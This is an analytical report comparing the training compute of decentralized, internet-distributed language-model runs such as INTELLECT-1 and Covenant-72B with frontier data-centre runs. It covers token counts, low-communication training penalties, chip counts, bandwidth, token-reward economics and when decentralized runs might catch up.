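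Data-centre developers also do test runs of large models on small amounts of text. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora Super* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel researchers trained a 220-billion-parameter model on the Aurora supercomputer for 100 billion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model for 4 trillion. The smaller model has a tenth as many active parameters (1 billion, compared with 10 billion) but was trained on 40 times as many tokens, so it used four times as much compute.

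### Training tokens over time

The largest decentralized runs stayed near 1 trillion training tokens from 2024 to 2026, while large data-centre runs with disclosed token counts used around 15 trillion or more.

| Year | Largest decentralized run | Data-centre runs with disclosed token counts | Largest frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-JT, 3.5 billion | PaLM, 780 billion | PaLM, 780 billion |
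| 2023 | unknown | LLaMA-2-70B, 2 trillion | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, undisclosed |
| 2024 | INTELLECT-1, 1 trillion | DeepSeek v3, 14.8 trillion | Llama 3.1 405B, 15.6 trillion |
| 2025 | Consilience 40B, 1.2 trillion | Kimi K2, 15.5 trillion; Llama 4 Behemoth, over 30 trillion | Grok 4, undisclosed |
| 2026 | Covenant-72B, 1.1 trillion | Marin, 18 trillion or more (planned) | GPT-6 Astra, undisclosed |

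Marin's figure is a planned total, and Open Athena expected pretraining to finish on 1 December 2026. Open Athena puts the total at 18 trillion tokens, while Huxiu reports 18.75 trillion.

Matching these token counts would take much more compute, even without a larger model. Training Covenant-72B on 15 trillion tokens would require 6.5e24 FLOP, almost 14 times as much as its actual training run. With the same participants working at the same pace, the run would last about three years.

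The token gap with the largest runs is unknown because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have not published the active parameters or token counts of their biggest models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. The token count can't be calculated from a compute estimate alone. For example, 5e26 FLOP is enough to train a model with 2.8 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, or one with 830 billion on 100 trillion.

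The analyst who estimated 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026 suggests that such a run might train a model with about 1.3 trillion active parameters on 160 trillion tokens, assuming 120 tokens per active parameter. That is 18 times as many active parameters as Covenant-72B and 145 times as many tokens. The figures depend on his assumptions and do not describe any particular model. If developers used larger models and fewer tokens, more of the gap would be in parameters.

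## Does the answer change if the runs are counted differently?

The gap nearly disappears if training across one company's own data centres counts as decentralized. Decentralized runs are still far behind the frontier under the other ways of counting, but some of these counts reverse the trend since 2024.

| Way of counting | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gap since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main series | 20,000 | 630 | 1,700 | 2,100 | probably wider |
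| Multi-data-centre runs count as decentralized | unknown | unknown | about 2 | unknown | no large gap |
| Fine-tunes get credit for the base model's compute | 180 | 630 | 140 | 290 | narrower |
| Runs dated by training instead of release | 160,000 | 4,300 | 1,000 | 2,100 | probably narrower |
| Comparison with the largest open-weight run | 3,000 | 630 | 130 | 80 | narrower |
| Adjusted for less learning per operation | not estimated | 840 to 1,100 | not estimated | 2,800 to 3,600 | probably wider |

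Some 2025 and 2026 figures use a record set in an earlier year, because no larger run of that kind is known.

### Training across a company's own data centres

Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest frontier run of 2023, across several data centres. Each superpod, a block of thousands of Google's TPU chips, held one copy of the model, and Google used data parallelism between superpods, according to a set of notes titled *multicluster training*. If such runs count as decentralized, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was also the largest decentralized run of 2023, and the ratio of frontier to decentralized compute that year was 1.

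The 2025 gap almost closes too. GPT-4.5, another multi-data-centre run, used about half as much compute as Grok 4 on the hardware estimate. Gemini 2.5 may have come closer. Epoch AI expects that it used between 5e25 and 5e26 FLOP, and the top of that range equals the estimate for Grok 4. That much compute would have taken 2 to 20 pods of 8,960 chips each, probably in two to four neighbouring buildings.

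Companies have been preparing to train over longer distances. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. When NVIDIA split the training of its 340-billion-parameter model between two distant data centres, it kept over 96% of the single-site speed. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that shortages of power and cooling were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres. More frontier runs may therefore use multiple sites in the next few years.

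These runs depend on links that no volunteer network has. Microsoft says the network joining its AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second, about 3.6 million times the 110 megabits per second upload speed reported for Covenant-72B. These runs also raise a different policy question, because Google still controls a run that it splits between two of its campuses, and a regulator can find the hardware. The main series therefore leaves such runs out.

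### Slower links between distant sites

Some recent runs fall between the two categories. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, similar to the faster links in INTELLECT-1. Existing internet connections between data centres could supply that speed. But Google owned the machines, and Douillard does not say whether the updates travelled over the public internet.

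Google's run could be large enough to matter. It would need 6.7 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B:

4.8e23 ÷ (6 × 12,000,000,000) = 6.7e12 tokens

Google trained the 12-billion-parameter version of its earlier Gemma 3 model on 12 trillion tokens, a normal amount for the company. With the same amount of text, the four-region run would have used 8.6e23 FLOP, and counting it would cut the 2026 gap to a factor of about 1,200. The run could also have been a much shorter test.

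Core Automation's run of November 2026 raises the same problem. The company trained a model with about 32 billion parameters at two sites about 9,000 miles apart, joined by a link of 25 gigabits per second. That is over 200 times Covenant-72B's upload speed but still slow for ordinary training. At 16 bits per number, one gradient is 512 gigabits and takes about 20 seconds to send. Whether the run is decentralized in the sense used here depends on whether the link was part of the public internet or a reserved line.

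The run's token count is not known, so we can only give a range for its compute. The following estimates assume that all 32 billion parameters are active. Matching the compute of Covenant-72B would take 2.5 trillion tokens. A demonstration on 100 billion tokens would have used 1.9e22 FLOP and would not change the main series. A full modern run on 15 trillion tokens would have used 2.9e24 FLOP and, if it counted, would reduce the 2026 gap to about 350. This is the only known run of 2026 that could change the main series substantially, although two sites with a fast link are very different from a network of volunteers.

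### Post-training and the base model's compute

INTELLECT-2 is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Prime Intellect released in May 2025. Prime Intellect started from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and improved it by reinforcement learning, with help from computers around the world. Epoch AI calls this the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run up to December 2025, with more than 800 contributing nodes.

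Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than pretraining because most of the work is writing answers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which contributors' machines downloaded the current model, tried mathematics and programming problems with it, and sent back the full reasoning. Trusted, centrally run machines then used the scored attempts to update the model. Contributors did not have to wait for each update, because they could keep working with a version that was a few steps old while relay servers sent them new versions in the background.

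Since anyone could contribute, Prime Intellect had to check that contributors had run the model. Each machine recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal state after every 32 tokens, which slowed it by about 1%. A checker could recompute the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the contributor produced the text, because it processed the finished answer all at once. Other checks caught contributors who cut answers short to save work or picked only easy problems.

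How much compute to credit to INTELLECT-2 depends on whether Alibaba's work counts. QwQ-32B is based on Qwen2.5-32B, and Alibaba reports about 18 trillion training tokens for the Qwen2.5 models:

6 × 32,000,000,000 × 18,000,000,000,000 = 3.5e24 FLOP

Counting all of this pretraining compute toward INTELLECT-2 would make it twelve times as large as Consilience and cut the 2025 gap from 1,700 times to about 140 times. But Alibaba did the pretraining conventionally, before Prime Intellect's contributors started.

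The decentralized part can be roughly estimated from the amount of text involved. Suppose the central machines made 200 rounds of updates, each from 4,000 attempts averaging 10,000 tokens. They would have trained on 8 billion tokens:

6 × 32,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 1.5e21 FLOP

Epoch AI reports that the contributors' network used four times as much compute as the training machines, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that the model could not learn from. That puts the decentralized part at about 6e21 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the base model's pretraining. This estimate relies on assumptions about the number of rounds and the length of the attempts, so it could be wrong by a factor of five or more. It would also be lower if the fourfold figure refers to chip time, since chips do relatively little arithmetic per second while generating text. But the contributors would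 have had to do almost 50 times as much work to match Consilience, so INTELLECT-2 does not change the 2025 record.

Counting the pretraining compute of base models would distort the 2022 comparison even more. With GPT-J's pretraining included, GPT-JT would count as 1.4e22 FLOP, and the 2022 gap would be about 180-fold. The gap would seem to have widened between 2022 and 2024, although it actually narrowed.

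INTELLECT-3 stays out of the series under any of these rules because Prime Intellect trained it centrally. Epoch AI thinks the model's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs that also combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

### Training dates and release dates

Frontier companies often release a model months after they finish training it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023. Dating it by training replaces PaLM as the largest run of 2022 and raises that year's gap from 20,000 to about 160,000:

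2.1e25 ÷ 1.3e20 = 160,000

The fall in the gap between 2022 and 2024 therefore does not depend on the use of release dates.

The effect on 2024 matters more. Counting GPT-4.5's estimated 2.6e26 FLOP towards 2024, when OpenAI probably trained it, raises that year's gap from 630-fold to 4,300-fold. Grok 3's training spanned 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took around 100 days, so xAI must have started in 2024 to release the model in February 2025.

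Covenant-72B also moves back a year, to 2025, because most of its training probably took place then. The 2025 gap is then about 1,000-fold, based on the training compute of Grok 4 and Covenant-72B. It could be larger if a frontier company trained a bigger model in late 2025 and released it in 2026.

Moving Covenant-72B out of 2026 leaves Pluralis-8B as the largest well-documented decentralized run of that year, and GPT-6 Astra used about 38,000 times as much compute. That ratio depends more on how the runs are dated than on what decentralized developers can do. A more sensible comparison takes the largest decentralized run and the largest frontier run trained by the end of each year, including those from earlier years. On that basis, the frontier run used 4,300 times as much compute as the decentralized run for 2024, 1,000 times for 2025 and 2,100 times for 2026.

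The gap has roughly halved since 2024 if runs are counted by training date, but has more than tripled if they are counted by release date. The difference comes almost entirely from GPT-4.5, whose compute is poorly known. If Epoch AI's lower estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores, is right, the 2024 gap by training date was about 1,100-fold and has since doubled. The claim that the gap has widened since 2024 is weaker than the main series suggests, because the 630-fold gap in that series compares INTELLECT-1 only with models that companies had already released.

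### Comparison with open-weight models

Most frontier companies keep their models' parameters private, while decentralized projects generally publish theirs. For someone who wants a model to download and modify, the largest open-weight run is a more natural comparison than Grok 4 or GPT-6 Astra.

One of the largest open-weight runs in 2022 was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the international research collaboration BigScience trained on 366 billion tokens. Training it took about 3.9e23 FLOP, or 3,000 times as much as GPT-JT. In 2024 the largest frontier run, Llama 3.1 405B, was open-weight, so the gap for that year remains 630-fold.

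Llama 3.1 405B still seems to have used the most training compute of any open-weight model with published parameter and token counts. Its lead over decentralized runs fell to 130 times with Consilience and 80 times with Covenant-72B. The gap is smaller if the comparison is with a newer model such as Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from 2025 that used about ten times as much compute as Consilience.

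On this measure, decentralized training has been catching up steadily, partly because decentralized runs grew while the compute record for open models didn't. Developers of open models moved to mixture-of-experts designs, which need less compute for the same number of parameters. The record, held by Llama 3.1 405B, may also be out of date, because some open-weight developers don't publish their token counts and one of them may have exceeded it.

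### Does each operation teach the model as much?

The gap has so far been calculated as if every operation were equally useful. Low-communication training may make less progress per operation, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. If averaging the copies loses some of what they learned, a decentralized run needs more compute to produce an equally good model.

The best measurements come from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), in which Google researchers compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They ran DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight copies of the model, called replicas, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each comparison used the same model size and the same amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned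 the learning rate and batch size separately for each method, so that poor settings would not distort the comparison. They then used the patterns they found to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, with up to four replicas.

Using more replicas increased the prediction error, but the increase was smaller for larger models. With eight replicas, the error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion.

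Small differences in error can represent a lot of compute. Charles and colleagues found that in ordinary training the error falls in proportion to the model's size raised to the power 0.0953. Because larger models also got proportionally more text, compute grew with the square of model size. Together these give a conversion:

compute needed for equal error = (DiLoCo error ÷ ordinary error)^(2 ÷ 0.0953)

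The exponent is about 21, so an error 1% higher costs about 23% more compute. For eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters:

(2.351 ÷ 2.326)^21 = 1.25

The last two columns of the table apply this conversion to the published errors.

| Parameters | Higher error, 4 replicas | Higher error, 8 replicas | Compute for equal error, 4 replicas | Compute for equal error, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
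| 35 million | 2.0% | 3.9% | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 180 million | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1.2x | 1.6x |
| 550 million | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 2.4 billion | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.06x | 1.25x |
| 10 billion | 0.3% | not tested | 1.06x | not tested |

Epoch AI summarizes these results as a 1.5-fold loss of compute when going from one node to eight. That figure fits the models with a few hundred million parameters but is too high for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Even measured against a single DiLoCo replica, which did slightly better than ordinary training, the larger model's loss would be about 1.35-fold.

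The penalty appears to be small for large models with few replicas, but it has not been shown to disappear. Charles and colleagues fitted curves that imply four replicas should match ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, and eight replicas at around 10 billion. However, four replicas still had 0.3% higher error than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, the same penalty as at 2.4 billion. Two replicas beat ordinary training by 0.2% at 10 billion parameters.

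Other evidence also points to a small penalty. In Google's tests with its Gemma 4 models, the version trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports results comparable to conventional training for dense and mixture-of-experts models, and found that the method did not hurt post-training. Lidin and colleagues report that in small-scale experiments their own method improved some benchmark scores compared with ordinary training on the same data.

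### What happens with thousands of replicas?

Epoch AI extends its 1.5-fold figure to 10,000 nodes, using what it describes as a naive calculation, and gets a sixfold loss. The calculation multiplies the loss by 1.5 for each eightfold increase in nodes. Ten thousand is about 8 to the power 4.4, and 1.5 to the power 4.4 is about 6.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The same reasoning gives a 2.7-fold loss at 10,000 nodes if it starts from the 1.25-fold loss measured at 2.4 billion parameters. A single formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to both model size and number of replicas gives about ninefold. All three numbers are extrapolations from at most eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many.

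The number of replicas can also be much smaller than the number of machines. In Covenant-72B each participant ran one replica on at least eight chips, and in Pluralis-8B it took seven machines to hold one copy of the model. A network of 10,000 graphics cards would not necessarily incur the penalty for 10,000 replicas.

### An adjusted gap for Covenant-72B

It is reasonable to apply these estimates to Covenant-72B. Its participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, as in the Google experiments, and it trained on 15 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 used in those experiments. On average, it combined updates from about 17 participants, only about twice the largest number that Charles and colleagues tested.

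If eight replicas cost a factor of 1.5, and the cost keeps growing at the same rate, 17 replicas cost a factor of 1.74. Covenant-72B would then have been worth as much as an ordinary run of 2.8e23 FLOP:

1e27 ÷ (4.8e23 ÷ 1.74) = 3,600

| Basis for the penalty | Compute penalty at 17 replicas | Adjusted gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 2,100 |
| Result at 2.4 billion parameters | 1.36 | 2,800 |
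| Epoch AI's 1.5-fold loss at eight nodes | 1.74 | 3,600 |
| Combined formula from Charles and colleagues | 1.95 | 4,100 |

The 2,800 figure is probably the best of these, because it is based on the largest model tested with eight replicas. Covenant-72B is 30 times larger than that model, and the penalty fell as models got larger. But its participants compressed their updates far more heavily than in the Google experiments, and near the end of the run the developers had to reduce the size of the shared updates because progress had stalled.

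The adjustment hardly affects the trend. INTELLECT-1 combined at most 14 machines, so the same two methods give penalties of 1.33 and 1.67 and raise the 2024 gap from 630 to between 840 and 1,100. Its true penalty may be a little higher because its machines trained alone for longer, 100 steps at a time. Charles and colleagues found that this makes the error somewhat worse, though less so for larger models. INTELLECT-1 also trained on five times as much text per parameter as their main experiments, but when they repeated some runs with up to 16 times as much text, DiLoCo with up to four replicas did about as well relative to ordinary training as before.

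None of these penalties is as large as the threefold uncertainty in the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

### Hardware efficiency is a separate loss

Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralized baseline on H100 chips. This figure measures how much text the hardware processed, while the penalties above concern how much the model learned from it.

The run processed 4.2 tokens per second for every trillion FLOP/s of its contributors' combined peak speed. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is a utilization of about 22%:

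4.2 × 6 × 8,600,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.22

By the same calculation, the centralized baseline ran at about 34%, which is ordinary for a data centre. Pluralis therefore needed about 1.6 times as much chip capacity as a data centre to process the same text in the same time. Slow links and machines joining and leaving during the run slowed it down.

The compute gap already accounts for this loss, because multiplying parameters by tokens counts only useful operations. A chip that sits idle waiting for data adds nothing to the total, so dividing Covenant-72B's 4.8e23 FLOP by 1.6 would count the idle time twice. The 63% figure is relevant when comparing the number of chips a network has with the compute it can deliver.

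Pluralis-8B's training error stayed close to a centralized run's, so decentralization seems to have done little harm to its learning. In tests on smaller models of about 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging the parameters.

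Loosely connected training can use hardware more efficiently than conventional training when machines fail often. Douillard reports that in simulations with a high rate of hardware failures, Decoupled DiLoCo used 88% of its capacity for useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional method. In the conventional method, one broken chip can halt all the others, whereas separate groups of machines can carry on without the group that failed.

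## Why are decentralized runs so much smaller?

Decentralized runs are small mainly because they have few chips. Covenant-72B used about 135 chips at a time, while OpenAI reportedly used over 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra. The largest decentralized runs lost less than half of their potential compute to slow internet links. Slow links might still hold back a run hundreds of times larger, but nobody has tried one.

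### Chips, speed, utilization and duration

Training compute is the number of chips times the peak speed per chip, utilization and training time, so the gap between two runs splits into the same four factors. Covenant-72B trained for about 81 days, with an average of 16.9 participants contributing at a time, each with at least eight B200s. A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

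Utilization can be worked out from the run's throughput. Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens per 30-step round, and a round took 21 minutes and 10 seconds, including the exchange of updates:

6 × 72,000,000,000 × 11,800,000 ÷ 1,270 = 4.0e15 FLOP/s per participant

Eight B200s have a combined peak of 1.8e16 FLOP/s, so utilization was about 22%. It was lower if many participants used more than eight chips, as some did. It could be higher because Templar cannot count tokens exactly, and participants with faster code could process more text than the organisers assumed.

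INTELLECT-1 reached 36 to 41% utilization even though its machines spent more of their time communicating than Covenant-72B's did. Most of Covenant-72B's slowdown therefore happened while its chips were computing. The organisers seem to have noticed this, since TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* describes a contest they ran after the model was finished, in which the submitted training code with the highest utilization won.

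The table breaks down the compute gap for two pairs of runs. INTELLECT-1's chip count changed during the run, so the table uses 45 H100s, the constant number that would have done the same work over the full 42 days at 37% utilization. For GPT-6 Astra, the table uses the 30% utilization and 100-day duration assumed in the hardware estimate.

| Factor | Llama 3.1 405B ÷ INTELLECT-1 | GPT-6 Astra ÷ Covenant-72B |
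|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 360 | 740 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1 | 1.2 (16-bit) or 2.4 (8-bit) |
| Utilization and duration together | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Training compute | 630 | 1,500 or 3,000 |

The number of chips accounts for nearly all of the gap in both cases. Decentralized developers could improve the other factors but would still be far behind. For example, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Extending Covenant-72B to nine months would have only slightly more than tripled its compute.

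### Hardware at the largest sites

Chip counts are easier to compare in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines by peak speed relative to an H100. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so Covenant-72B's contributors had about 310 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI also tracks the largest single data centre over time.

| Date | Decentralized network | H100-equivalents | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents | Ratio |
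|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | INTELLECT-1, at its peak | 112 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 890 |
| October 2025 | Covenant-72B | 310 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 1,200 |
| November 2026 | none larger known | 310 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 4,800 |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest sites had about 300,000 H100-equivalents each. Its later data shows 370,000 for October 2025 and 470,000 by late December. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI, by November 2026 xAI's Colossus 2 had almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 1 million.

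A company rarely uses a whole site for one training run, so these ratios don't measure the gap in training compute. But GPT-6 Astra's training run may have used nearly a whole site. The Abilene site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, roughly what 100,000 of OpenAI's new GPUs would provide, which makes the reported chip count more believable.

### Where Epoch AI's 300-fold ratio comes from

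Epoch AI's figure of 9e17 FLOP/s for the network training Covenant-72B is 13 times the speed implied by the run's own data. It is probably the peak speed of all the participants' chips. With an average of 24.4 active participants and a B200 peak of 4.5e15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, the total is:

24.4 × 8 × 4.5e15 = 8.8e17 FLOP/s

Sustaining 9e17 at 30% utilization would instead have taken about 670 B200s, or 83 participants with eight each.

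The frontier data centre's 3e20 FLOP/s assumes 30% utilization, so its peak would be 1e21 FLOP/s, about 1,100 times the network's peak. The ratio in useful operations is higher, about 4,400, because the network's chips ran at only 11% of their 8-bit peak and some updates went unused.

### Time spent communicating

Communication took a fairly small share of the time in both of the best-documented runs. INTELLECT-1's machines trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges. Jaghouar and colleagues say each exchange took one to seven minutes, while Lidin and colleagues cite an average of 8.3 minutes when about 14 machines took part. At 8.3 minutes per exchange, the machines were idle 18% of the time, and instant communication would have let them do 22% more training.

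Covenant-72B's participants communicated for only 70 seconds per 20 minutes of training, so instant communication would have allowed only about 6% more training compute in the same time. Better compression more than offset the extra communication required by the larger model and more frequent exchanges.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the link speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. Even after 146-fold compression, an update for the whole model comes to 15.8 gigabits. Each participant uploaded one update and downloaded up to 20:

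- Upload: 15.8 ÷ 0.11 = 143 seconds
- Download: 20 × 15.8 ÷ 0.5 = 632 seconds

At those limits, communication would take almost 13 minutes per round. The limits may have applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips, which would cut the total to about 97 seconds, or the real connections may have been faster. But even 13 minutes would have made each round only 1.6 times as long as with instant links, and the compute gap is more than 1,000 times larger than that factor.

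Home connections are a more serious problem. Before the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with over 1,700 consumer graphics cards, some on links as slow as 80 megabits per second. Snewin calculates in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that passing one sequence of text from one layer to the next would take about 5 seconds at 100 megabits per second, or about 3 minutes for all 32 layers. Pluralis cut this a hundredfold through compression. Machines still dropped out so often that some managed to average their updates with only 10% of their peers.

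Those 1,700 cards also had little computing power. Snewin lists the RTX 3090, one of the faster cards he mentions, at 3.56e13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. If every card had been a 3090 and had run twice as fast with 16-bit numbers, together they would have matched about 54 B200s.

### Epoch AI's case that hardware is the limit

Epoch AI argues that bandwidth will not limit decentralized training any time soon and that assembling enough chips will be harder. Its calculation starts from INTELLECT-1, which saved bandwidth only by exchanging updates infrequently and rounding them to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut the traffic eightfold. The same links could then support a model eight times larger and a run with about 64 times the compute.

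Sending updates while the chips keep training would help further. INTELLECT-1 computed for about five times as long as it communicated, so there was plenty of time in which to hide the exchange. But a larger model would normally train on a larger cluster, which finishes each round sooner and leaves less time for the exchange. Epoch AI therefore allows for a model only about twice as large, and a run with four times the compute. Together, these changes give:

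6e22 × 64 × 4 = 1.5e25 FLOP

That is 32 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used and a little less than GPT-4 used, but only about one sixty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI expects other techniques to allow larger runs, but acknowledges that developers have not tested many of them at scale or in combination. The argument is therefore strong for runs somewhat larger than today's decentralized runs, but weaker for runs the size of current frontier runs.

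Covenant-72B supports the first part of the argument, since heavier compression allowed a much larger model with little time lost to communication. Participation was also lower than the organisers had planned, which suggests the run could have used more hardware.

But with a cap of 20 updates per round, even a hundred more participants would have raised the average from 16.9 updates to at most 20. One reason for such limits is that a few bad updates can spoil the shared model. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar* puts the share of errors that training can tolerate at 5 to 7.5%, whereas Bitcoin can tolerate up to 49% dishonest participants. In an earlier run, one person disrupted the whole network by sending updates with enormous values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it.

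### Nobody has tested hundreds of large participants

At Covenant-72B's speed per participant, using 1e27 FLOP in 81 days would take about 36,000 participants:

1e27 ÷ (4.0e15 × 81 × 86,400) = 36,000

The best evidence against Epoch AI's view is that models learn less well when so many machines train separately. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports encouraging results for dense models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, but from tests with only eight groups of machines.

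*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports tests with up to 128 copies of a model, where earlier studies had stopped at around 16 to 20. The copies exchanged updates every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B. Every low-communication method did worse as the number of copies grew. With 128 copies of a 178-million-parameter model, the paper's own method, which did better than DiLoCo, had a prediction error 9.7% higher than ordinary training. By the conversion used earlier for Google's DiLoCo experiments, making up that difference would take about seven times as much compute:

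1.097^21 = 7

The figure of seven is only a rough guide, because Covenant-72B is 400 times larger than that test model and the penalty shrinks as models grow. No experiment shows how far it shrinks with 128 copies of a large model, let alone thousands.

*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) offers an explanation. If the total amount of text stays fixed, adding copies of the model gives each copy a smaller batch, which makes its gradients noisier. Each copy's optimizer uses its own recent gradients to decide how far to move each parameter. The optimizer then transforms these gradients in a way that averaging the copies afterwards cannot fully undo.

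A network of 36,000 participants could not keep each participant's batch as large as in Covenant-72B. It would process 14 billion tokens per step and get through all of Covenant-72B's training text in about 80 steps.

Traffic is a smaller obstacle. In Covenant-72B, each participant downloaded everyone else's selected updates, so the downloads would have been ten times larger with 200 contributors instead of 20. A central server could avoid this by adding up the updates and sending out only the total. At 8 bits per parameter, the total for a 72-billion-parameter model would be at most 576 gigabits, however many people took part.

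The alternative is to have a few very large participants. Twenty sites with 5,000 B200s each would have 100,000 chips in all but only 20 copies of the model, about as many as Covenant-72B had. Bandwidth would then matter more, because each site would finish its training steps much faster. Suppose the sites trained a dense model with 1.3 trillion parameters, 18 times as many as Covenant-72B, and each processed ten times as much text per step:

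- Computing per round: 20 minutes × 18 × 10 ÷ 625 = 5.8 minutes
- Communication per round: 70 seconds × 18 = 21 minutes

Each site would have 625 times as many chips as a Covenant-72B participant. With Covenant-72B's links, the sites would be idle more than three-quarters of the time, but links 20 times faster would cut the communication to about a minute. Getting that bandwidth is mostly a matter of money, and an organisation that can afford 5,000 B200s can probably afford the faster links too.

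### What a run costs and what participants earn

Covenant-72B's computing would have cost about $1.8 million at the $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. This assumes an average of 24.4 active participants, each running eight B200s at about $900 a day, for 81 days. The estimate falls within the $500,000 to $5 million that TAO Daily's *Covenant AI* gives as the usual computing cost of pretraining a production-ready model. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, about 270 times as much. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $1.8 million every 24 minutes.

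Prime Intellect relied on sponsors for INTELLECT-1's machines, while Covenant-72B relied on token rewards. Bittensor regularly issues new tokens to the projects on its network, which pass some on to the people who supply computers. Since November 2025, a project's share of new tokens has depended on how much money investors move into or out of it (Gaspar, 2026, *State of Bittensor*). When participants sell their tokens to pay for hardware, money flows out and the project's share can fall, so projects can benefit from destroying, or "burning", tokens that would otherwise go to participants.

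Templar burned half of its participant rewards during the Covenant-72B run, according to TAO Daily. In the contest that followed, it burned about 95%, and the winner received the remaining 5%, worth roughly $5,000 a day. At the token's price during the contest, the full rewards were worth about $100,000 a day, so the half paid out during the run would have been worth about $50,000 a day, more than twice the estimated $22,000 daily cost of the hardware. Participants probably earned less, because the token's price surged after news of the model spread.

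Even the full $100,000 a day would pay for about 110 participants with eight B200s each. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need about 36,000 such participants, costing $32 million a day, or $2.6 billion over 81 days. The combined value of Bittensor's main tokens was about $2.4 billion in spring 2026. Better utilization would reduce the number of participants needed, but not by a factor of hundreds.

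Token rewards are also unreliable. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, it sold its tokens, and the prices of its three projects' tokens fell by up to 40% almost immediately. Gaspar, who discloses a financial interest in the network, says critics see the rewards as subsidies for products that could not compete without them. He fairly adds that the same could be said of venture-funded AI companies, but those companies have raised far more money.

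### Why large companies stay out

The companies with enough chips have little reason to join an internet run. Epoch AI expects them to keep building their own data centres, which are more efficient and pose fewer engineering problems. A volunteer network would also add almost nothing to their computing power. xAI used the least hardware of the five frontier developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025, yet it had about 615,000 H100-equivalents, around 2,000 times as many as Covenant-72B's contributors.

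The need to keep models secret is another likely obstacle. Every participant in Covenant-72B held a full copy of the model, which suits a project that publishes its parameters but not a company that sells access to a private model. Splitting the model between machines, as Pluralis does, would reduce this problem but make the run more dependent on fast network connections.

Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research on low-communication training, but Epoch AI says they are interested partly because they want to reuse older hardware and keep runs going when machines fail. They can do both with chips they already own.

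## Could decentralized runs catch up with the frontier?

Decentralized runs are very unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. At the growth rates Epoch AI published in December 2025, they would catch up in the early 2030s. Growth since 2024 has been so much slower that extrapolating from it hardly yields a catch-up date.

### The catch-up formula

If decentralized runs grow faster than frontier runs, the compute gap shrinks each year by the ratio of the two growth rates. The largest runs are equal when the gap reaches 1, which takes:

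years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a gap of 1,000, 20-fold decentralized growth and fivefold frontier growth, the result is:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) = 6.91 ÷ 1.39 = 5.0 years

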